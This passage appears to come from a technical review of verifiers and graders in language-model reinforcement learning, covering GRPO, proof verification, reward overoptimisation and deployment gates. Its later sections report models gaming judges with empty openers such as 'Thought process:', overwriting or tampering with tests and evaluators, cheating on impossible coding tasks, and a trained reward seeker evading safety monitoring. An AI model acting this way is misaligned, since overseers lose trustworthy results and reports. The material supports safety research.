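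Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the updates from problems that the generator almost always or almost never solves, as Lambert points out. Without the division, a problem with one success in eight answers produces 44% as much total upward push as a problem with four successes. With the division, it produces 66% as much. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to remove this bias, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Another variant, DAPO, saves computation by discarding problems on which every answer failed. Neither change lets the generator learn from a problem it never solves.

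### Grading steps or results

GRPO can also work with process verification, so that a false step no longer earns the same credit as a sound one. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a method that normalises the rewards for individual steps, then gives each token the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones. If a solution's three steps have normalised rewards of +0.5, −1.5 and +0.4, their tokens receive −0.6, −1.1 and +0.4. The faulty second step gets the heaviest penalty, but the sound first step is also penalised because its sum includes the second step's reward.

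In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* was the leading evidence for judging solutions step by step. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and training used only the labels up to each solution's first mistake. The reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scored about 60%. The researchers mostly had people label wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly, and they estimated from smaller simulations that this selection makes data 2.6 times as useful. When the reward model chose among many solutions from one generator, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for majority voting.

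But those experiments only selected among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, and a score that ranks a fixed generator's answers well may no longer do so once a generator is trained to raise it.

Early in R1's development, DeepSeek ran into problems with process reward models and gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects unfolded, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The generator could also exploit a model that judged its steps, and retraining that model complicated the rest of the training process. R1's reasoning rewards therefore depended on results and format, and DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language.

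Developers now also have a safety reason not to grade the steps. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to detect misbehaviour, and they worry that grading this reasoning would teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, as it explains in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. *Let's Verify Step by Step* had earlier argued that process supervision benefits alignment because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. The two positions are compatible if a developer grades the steps of a proof that the model submits and leaves its private working ungraded.

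Researchers returned to step-level rewards in 2026, with more caution about learned graders. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level supervision to GRPO but warns against using a process reward model as the main reward, since a generator can exploit the model's quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with a program. Each operation the generator can use has declared input and output types, and the program checks every step against them. This requires no step labels, but a step can pass the check and still be a poor choice.

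A verifier may learn to check steps without being rewarded for it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for its verdict on a whole solution. The verifier writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict. Attempts that judge the steps correctly tend to reach the correct verdict, so they earn higher advantages. The argument holds when the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the verdict depends on the written reasoning. A verifier that could guess the outcome from the final line could earn the reward without checking the steps.

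### Tasks without a single right answer

Many requests have no reference answer to check a response against, so developers can instead write a rubric and have a language model mark each criterion. For a letter explaining a rent increase to a tenant, the criteria might include the correct date, the legal notice period and a civil tone. The reward is the share of criteria met, perhaps with extra weight for the important ones, and the rest of the training is unchanged. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists rubric-based rewards among the training methods that now rely on imperfect verifiers, because getting correct labels from human experts takes time and money.

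The group comparison works less well with such graders than with an answer key. Suppose four drafts of the letter score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four bad drafts that score 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 have the same advantages. So do four drafts that score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, where the differences may be only noise in the grader. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these small differences up, so they affect training as much as large ones.

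R1's developers kept rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, and used reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored each response by itself, including its reasoning.

### Grading proofs, and grading the grader

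Proofs are hard to grade with an answer key because they often have no final number to compare, and when they do, a correct number can follow from an invalid argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often declared invalid proofs correct. They therefore built a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and trained a generator on its scores.

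Training the verifier began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier to list the issues in a proof and score it. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

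A verifier can earn this reward for a correct score even when its reasons are wrong. For example, if a proof deserves 0 because it skips a case, a verifier that scores it 0 for a division by zero still earns full reward, even if the proof contains no division. To fix this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier on those grades to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a correct score with invented reasons no longer earns full reward. By the second verifier's own scoring, which is not an independent measure, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

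Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof together tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws, so they rewarded the assessment too. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the generator's reward. The other 0.24 depends on how close the generator's score for its proof comes to the verifier's, multiplied by the score from the second check on its analysis. The table assumes that the output has the right format and that the second check fully approves accurate assessments.

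| Proof, as the verifier scores it | Generator's own score | For the proof | For the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Complete (1) | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor gaps (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps (0.5) | 1 | 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for claiming that a flawed proof is correct, and the highest reward for a correct proof. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix flaws in its draft before submitting it.

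A better generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier must also improve, which requires new labelled proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the second check examines every analysis that reports a flaw. If it confirms enough analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to mathematicians. The procedure relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find, as Leike says of bug reports. In the last two rounds it replaced human labelling, and its labels agreed well with the experts' in spot checks. If the verifier missed a flaw in every analysis, the proof would still enter the training data labelled as perfect.

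The finished model, which both writes and checks proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human entrant. Mathematicians graded these proofs. For each problem, the model started from 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, so the scores do not separate the effect of training from the effect of this extensive search. In a test without refinement, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of high-school competition level, but the final verifier from the model's own training judged the proofs and may have favoured it.

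### Scoring attempts or copying experts

A developer could skip the verifier and fine-tune the generator on solutions by experts or a stronger model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) examines when scoring a model's own attempts works better than copying those solutions.

The analysis compares copying methods, which train on *n* correct solutions from an expert, with scoring methods, which train on *n* of the model's own attempts and their scores. The model can write up to *H* tokens, and its score is the number of tokens left when it reaches the solution, so shorter correct answers score higher. In the worst case, any copying method falls short of the best expert by at least an amount proportional to *H*/√*n*. A simple scoring method falls short by at most an amount proportional to *H*/*n*. Quadrupling *n* halves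 the first bound and quarters the second. If *n* grows in proportion to *H*, the first bound grows as √*H* while the second stays constant.

Experts solve the same problem in many ways, some directly and some after trying two dead ends. A model that copies correct solutions gets no signal that the direct one was better, and it uses up training examples learning to reproduce the detours. A verifier's scores distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so the model does not have to reproduce every style.

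The result requires that correct solutions vary a lot in length and that the model already does noticeably better than its own average some of the time, or there would be no good attempts to reinforce. When Setlur and colleagues sampled from a Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, about a quarter of the correct solutions beat the average by the required margin. The expert must also resemble the model being trained, so the theorem doesn't cover a small model copying a far stronger one. That can work well, as when DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on R1's reasoning and they outperformed their original versions.

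On MATH, Setlur and colleagues compared copying with best-of-N, using a verifier trained on the model's own labelled attempts. Best-of-N reached the same performance with about an eighth as many tokens at test time and about a sixth as much training data. The verifier was used only to select among outputs in these experiments. They thought reinforcement learning would take too much compute on outputs this long, so they tried it only on an artificial task of producing a hidden sequence. On that task, reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert up to a fairly large token budget, then did worse, probably because the verifier became less accurate on long outputs. Copying did better on problems whose solutions varied little, where the verifier's mistakes hurt performance more than the detours in the copied solutions did.

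### What learning to judge does for solving

The previous section described a reward for judging solutions instead of producing them. Chen and colleagues tried it on three small Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The table gives average percentage accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
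| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

The differences in accuracy are small and uneven. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the largest model solved 18.1% of the problems after training on solving and 11.7% after training on judging. The difference in length is much larger. The same model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem after training on judging, about a quarter of the 4,458 it used after training on solving. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in half-finished solutions and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered far more often than the one trained to solve, which supports their explanation that it detects errors sooner.

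The claim that practice at solving problems does not teach a model to judge solutions looks weaker for the largest model tested. When judging another model's solutions, the smallest model was right 46.0% of the time after solving practice and 62.3% after judging practice, while the largest was right 68.8% and 69.5% of the time. The advantage of separate judging practice may therefore shrink as models grow, but Chen and colleagues tested no larger models and nothing outside mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 put judging first at a far larger scale. Each round trained the verifier, then started the generator from the verifier's weights. The results are consistent with judging practice helping a model solve problems, but they don't measure how much it helps.

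### What laboratories disclose about their graders

DeepSeek has published unusually concrete details, including reward formulas, the numbers of training pairs and the full instructions given to the proof graders. Other disclosures in 2026 resulted from mistakes.

OpenAI revealed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its training, against its own policy. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually do damage, and is changing its internal processes to prevent a repeat. Redwood Research, an outside group, concluded in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would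 otherwise have caused.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error of the same kind had affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the smaller error. DeepSeek deliberately let its safety reward model for R1 read the reasoning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic report exposing it by accident.

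After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI found the words especially common in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. One of the reward signals in training had given higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

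## What happens when a generator is optimised against an imperfect verifier

ChatGPT came to mention goblins habitually in its answers because training amplified a quirk in one reward signal. Most verifier errors are not amplified this way. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can learn to trigger the error.

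### Random errors

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so its true-accept rate *t* and false-accept rate *f* stay the same whatever an answer looks like. If the generator is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

The first *f* is the same for every answer, so comparing answers within a group cancels it and leaves the true accuracy multiplied by *t* − *f*. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 40% raises the expected reward from 0.34 to 0.42. The signal is a fifth weaker than it would be with a perfect verifier, but higher accuracy still earns a higher reward.

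Statisticians call *t* − *f* Youden's index, or *J*. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how *J* affects training that compares answers within a group. On average, a correct answer's weight exceeds a wrong answer's by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore improves the generator if *J* is positive, makes no progress if *J* is zero and makes the generator worse if *J* is negative. In their idealised model, which has no time limit and no penalty for drift, every positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy, and noise only affects how long that takes. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs while corrupting the test results at random, it improved or deteriorated according to the sign of *J*, as predicted.

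False accepts did more harm than false rejections, however. At *J* = 0.3, training with mostly false rejections ended at 16.0%, and training with mostly false accepts at 14.6%, compared with 20.8% without noise. The formula may explain why. For a generator that is right on 10% of attempts, a verifier that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones gives a σ of 0.17 and a difference in weight of 1.76. A verifier that accepts all correct answers and 70% of wrong ones has the same *J*, but σ is 0.44 and the difference is only 0.68.

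Some generators tolerate very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a penalty for drift, and random errors lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. When training time is limited, errors that only slow learning can still leave the final model worse.

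*Spurious Rewards* reported a result that seems to contradict the theory. Random rewards, for which *J* is zero, raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on the same 500 problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe several competing explanations. One is that the test problems were in the model's training data, since the model could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each. Researchers have not settled on an explanation, but old benchmarks can evidently make a useless verifier look good.

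### Errors the generator can reproduce

Suppose a generator answers the problem about Tim's subscriptions eight times and gets it right twice. A judge accepts both correct answers and one wrong answer that begins "Thought process:". The three accepted answers each get a weight of +1.29, and the other five each get −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones.

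If the judge's mistake was random, most similar answers will get a weight of −0.77 next time, so on average training makes them less likely. If the phrase fools the judge every time, every answer that contains it gets a positive weight and the phrase spreads. Once all eight answers contain it, their weights are all zero, so training no longer corrects anything. The expected reward at any point in training is still *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*, but the generator can now increase it by raising *f*, which is often easier than raising *p*.

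Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this kind in an otherwise exact checker. They trained models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Accuracy started at about 20% and reached 85.6% with the exact checker. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the accepted word was instead "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

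The trigger "Certainly" opened ordinary worked solutions, most of them correct. With "python", the model wrote a program it could not run and then invented the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the weights that an exact checker would have given to all the answers containing a trigger. If the average is positive, the trigger tends to accompany good work, and accuracy levels off. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training collapses. A rare trigger with a negative average tends to disappear, because the correctly rewarded answers displace it.

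A low initial error rate did not guarantee a good result. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. They then halved this band, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This reduced the checker's initial error rate, but the generator ended up worse, probably because the remaining mistakes all pushed it in the same direction.

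False rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to use repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic.

Rule-based checks that compare answers have an advantage because they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues in which such a check rejected 10.4% of correct answers to competition problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests are also rule-based, but they mostly err by accepting incorrect code.

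### When scores keep rising and quality falls

Overoptimisation means raising a verifier's score until real quality levels off or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Cobbe and colleagues observed it in 2021, when drawing more than about 400 candidates led their verifier to select worse answers.

Measuring overoptimisation properly requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a generator against one of the smaller models and treated the large model's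 score as the true quality.

They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-N the divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so *d* is 1.1 for 8 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. True quality, counted from the generator's starting level, followed two simple curves:

- best-of-N: *d*(α − β*d*)
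- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality under best-of-N peaks at *d* = 2, or about 150 candidates. At 60,000 candidates, it has lost a third of the gain it had at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

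Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked higher and after more optimisation. In the illustration, halving β doubles the best achievable gain, but reaching it takes about 24 million candidates. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting generator than best-of-N does, so it benefits more from a robust reward model. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

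A larger generator did not exploit the reward model more. Its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the difference between the reward model's score and true quality was about the same. This is mildly reassuring if generators become larger than their verifiers, but the experiment compared only two generator sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can manipulate a reward model strategically, which theirs could not.

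If a score is true quality plus well-behaved random noise, selecting high scores partly selects answers whose noise happened to be high. When noise accounts for half the variation in the scores, true quality rises half as fast as the score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true quality mainly to patterns that held in the reward model's training data but fail elsewhere, which the generator can exploit. For instance, longer answers may have been better among those the raters compared, and the generator then writes answers longer than any of them.

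Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on people's comparisons of outputs, but this does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

### A more cautious way to choose

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explained why best-of-N goes wrong even with a reward model that is accurate on average. Suppose one answer comes up in 1% of attempts, and the reward model overrates it by half a point on a scale from 0 to 1. This adds only 0.0025 to the reward model's mean squared error, so the flaw hardly shows in testing. Among 100 candidates, however, the answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and best-of-N will often select it because of its inflated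 score.

In general, if ε² is the mean squared error, an answer that appears once in *N* attempts can be overrated by as much as ε√*N*. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

*C*/*N* + ε√*N*

where *C* measures how rarely the generator produces ideal answers. If any correct answer counts as ideal and the generator is right 5% of the time, *C* is 20. Drawing four times as many candidates divides the first term by four and doubles the second. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall really does grow with √*N*. A developer would have to stop at the right *N*, which varies from prompt to prompt and which nobody knows in advance.

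Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, does not automatically return the top-scoring candidate:

1. Draw *N* candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, and choose λ so that the weights average 1. The developer sets β, and a larger β means more caution.
3. Return a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.

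If one of eight candidates scores 0.9, three score 0.6 and four score 0.2, best-of-N always returns the top candidate. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.475, and the method returns the top candidate 53% of the time and each of the middle three 16% of the time. With β = 0.3, it returns the top candidate 32% of the time, each of the middle three 19% and each of the bottom four 3%.

The weight limits how much more likely any answer can become. With β = 0.1 in this example, the limit is a factor of 5.25. An overrated answer that the generator produces once in 10,000 attempts would therefore be selected about once in 1,900, however many candidates the developer draws.

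Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with 8,192 candidates per problem. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy on school arithmetic over the unaided generator, a small model called Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error are about one point.

| Reward model | Weights | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
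| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic method prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but made no clear difference with the two strongest. Replacing the reward model helped far more than replacing the selection rule. The comparison favours the pessimistic method because the researchers report its results for the best value of β. Their theory predicts that a well-chosen *N* does nearly as well as the pessimistic method on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) found that the shortfall for verifiers that only accept or reject depends on *J* and on the generator's distribution of answers.

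### Empty answers that pass

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a generator's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The generator had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them, even though it was given the correct answer each time and only had to check whether the response matched. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs eventually consisted of "Thought Process:".

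Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer, including a single colon and a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted such responses, as a percentage, on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
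| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. The last two commercial models in the table did far better, but on another set of questions o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. All of these judges are now at least a year old, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that ordinary tests of judging missed the weakness, which was discovered when a generator exploited it during training.

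A generator can repeatedly find gaps in a verifier. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

### Gaps in tests and tests that the generator can change

Coding models train against unit tests, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the naturally occurring gaps in one suite that developers already use. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems. False accepts did not increase over 800 training steps. The gaps differed from one problem to the next, so the generator had no single trick to learn.

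The danger is greater when the generator can alter the test. Khalifa and colleagues trained models in a setting where the models could overwrite the test program. Two of eight models learned to do so, and their true performance stalled. The researchers also fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before the reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

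Wu and Tang describe a delayed version of this. Their models first tried to tamper with the evaluator and failed, then went back to solving problems before later attempts at tampering succeeded. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. A developer who looked for cheating only while the models were back to solving problems would have found little.

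Leading models still cheat on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. Claude Mythos Preview did so 37.5% of the time in one condition and 20.0% in another, according to *Reward Hacking*, an index of Anthropic's report on the model. These were the lowest rates of any model in the comparison.

### Whether cheating spreads

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect researchers now call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved.

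In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same result. They fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the resulting misalignment as strong and consistent. In that paper's own experiment, which used reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do so in unfamiliar environments, but it showed little misbehaviour unrelated to reward. The synthetic documents may therefore explain part of Anthropic's result, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

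A later Anthropic experiment, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, falls between the two. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It behaved well where there was no clear grader, but this is limited reassurance because many real tasks have an obvious test of success.

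After several security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it was repairing or removing environments that encourage misbehaviour. The commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that the company also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning.

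### How well the remedies work

Larger verifiers usually help, though the Qwen judges are a clear exception. In work by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a generator reached a best reward of 0.704 when trained against a verifier with 4 billion weights, and 0.871 against one with 30 billion. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models were harder to overoptimise.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how much it improves the generator in training. xVerify judged answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based check, but using it as the reward improved the generator by only 0.8 points. TinyV, a small model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based check has rejected, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

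Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than combining the same number of independent judges would. Kohli found that nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Hidden or tamper-proof tests have been among the most effective fixes. Thaman found that 13 leading models exploited the graders of tool-use tasks at rates between 0% and 22.3%. Securing the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles in which the generator was supposed to infer a rule but could get full marks by listing the right label for every example. When they added a second check on an equivalent version of each puzzle, the difference between reward and true performance stayed close to zero. However, these fixes are specific to each task, and writing good tests is hard to automate. In an audit by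 Rajan, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Updating the verifier's training data is effective against known weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues trained their robust judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. It rejected empty phrases it had never seen and agreed with human graders as well as before, but they did not train a generator against it. Li and colleagues did train generators against a judge, after retraining it on phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false accepts per training run dropped from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had previously collapsed did so again. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

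Developers can also keep collecting fresh labels during training. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to true quality. Sixteen rounds would therefore bring only twice the benefit of four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker once every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the trigger alongside its correct work.

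Early stopping requires no extra computation, but a developer has to know when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drift had no benefit beyond that of early stopping, since true quality at any given distance from the starting generator was the same with or without it. The right time to stop varies widely. Reward and true performance diverged after about 250 steps in Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles and after about 450 in a study of mathematics verifiers, while Li and colleagues' collapsing runs had converged on empty outputs within about 170. The verifier's score keeps rising in all these cases, so developers can't use it to tell when to stop.

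The evidence for all these remedies is thin. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during actual reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Measuring whether verifiers keep up

Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.42. Training raises it to 0.80. If the verifier's error rates have not changed, the generator is now right 87.5% of the time. But the training curve would look the same if the generator were still right only 40% of the time and had learned to get 73% of its wrong answers accepted.

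Telling them apart requires fresh labels. At regular points in training, a developer would draw new outputs from the current generator, have an exact check or human experts label a sample, and calculate the true accuracy and both verifier acceptance rates. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting these rates at least at the start and end of training, along with deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

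To find out whether verifiers improve quickly enough to keep up with generators, researchers would have to repeat this with a series of increasingly strong generators, each trained against a stronger verifier than the last. Verifiers would be keeping up if the false-accept rate at the end of training stayed level or fell along the series. They would be falling behind if that rate rose, even if each new verifier started with a lower rate than the last. Gupta and Joshi found no direct measurement of this. The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose verifiers had no answer key. As the generators became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifiers caught fell from 68% to 17%, even though nobody had trained those generators to fool them.

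The labels must come from a source that the generator cannot also fool. Liu and colleagues trained a generator against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, and measured true quality with a stronger model. The generator learned to write answers that fooled both the judge and the stronger model.

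## How verifiers gate answers and actions at deployment

At deployment, a wrong verdict lets a bad output through or blocks a good one, whereas in training it barely changes the generator's weights and later verdicts may cancel it out. How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the generator produces bad outputs.

### Responses and thresholds

A gate can respond to a suspect output in several ways, and the choice determines what a false alarm costs.

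| Response | Example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A chatbot stops in the middle of a chemistry answer | The user gets no answer |
| Return for revision | A coding agent receives the reason for a denial and tries another command | An extra attempt |
| Abstain | A medical system declines a question because its answer has a low score | The user has to look elsewhere |
| Use a weaker model | A model with less dangerous abilities answers instead | A worse answer |
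| Ask a person | An agent waits for its user to approve an action | Delay and attention |

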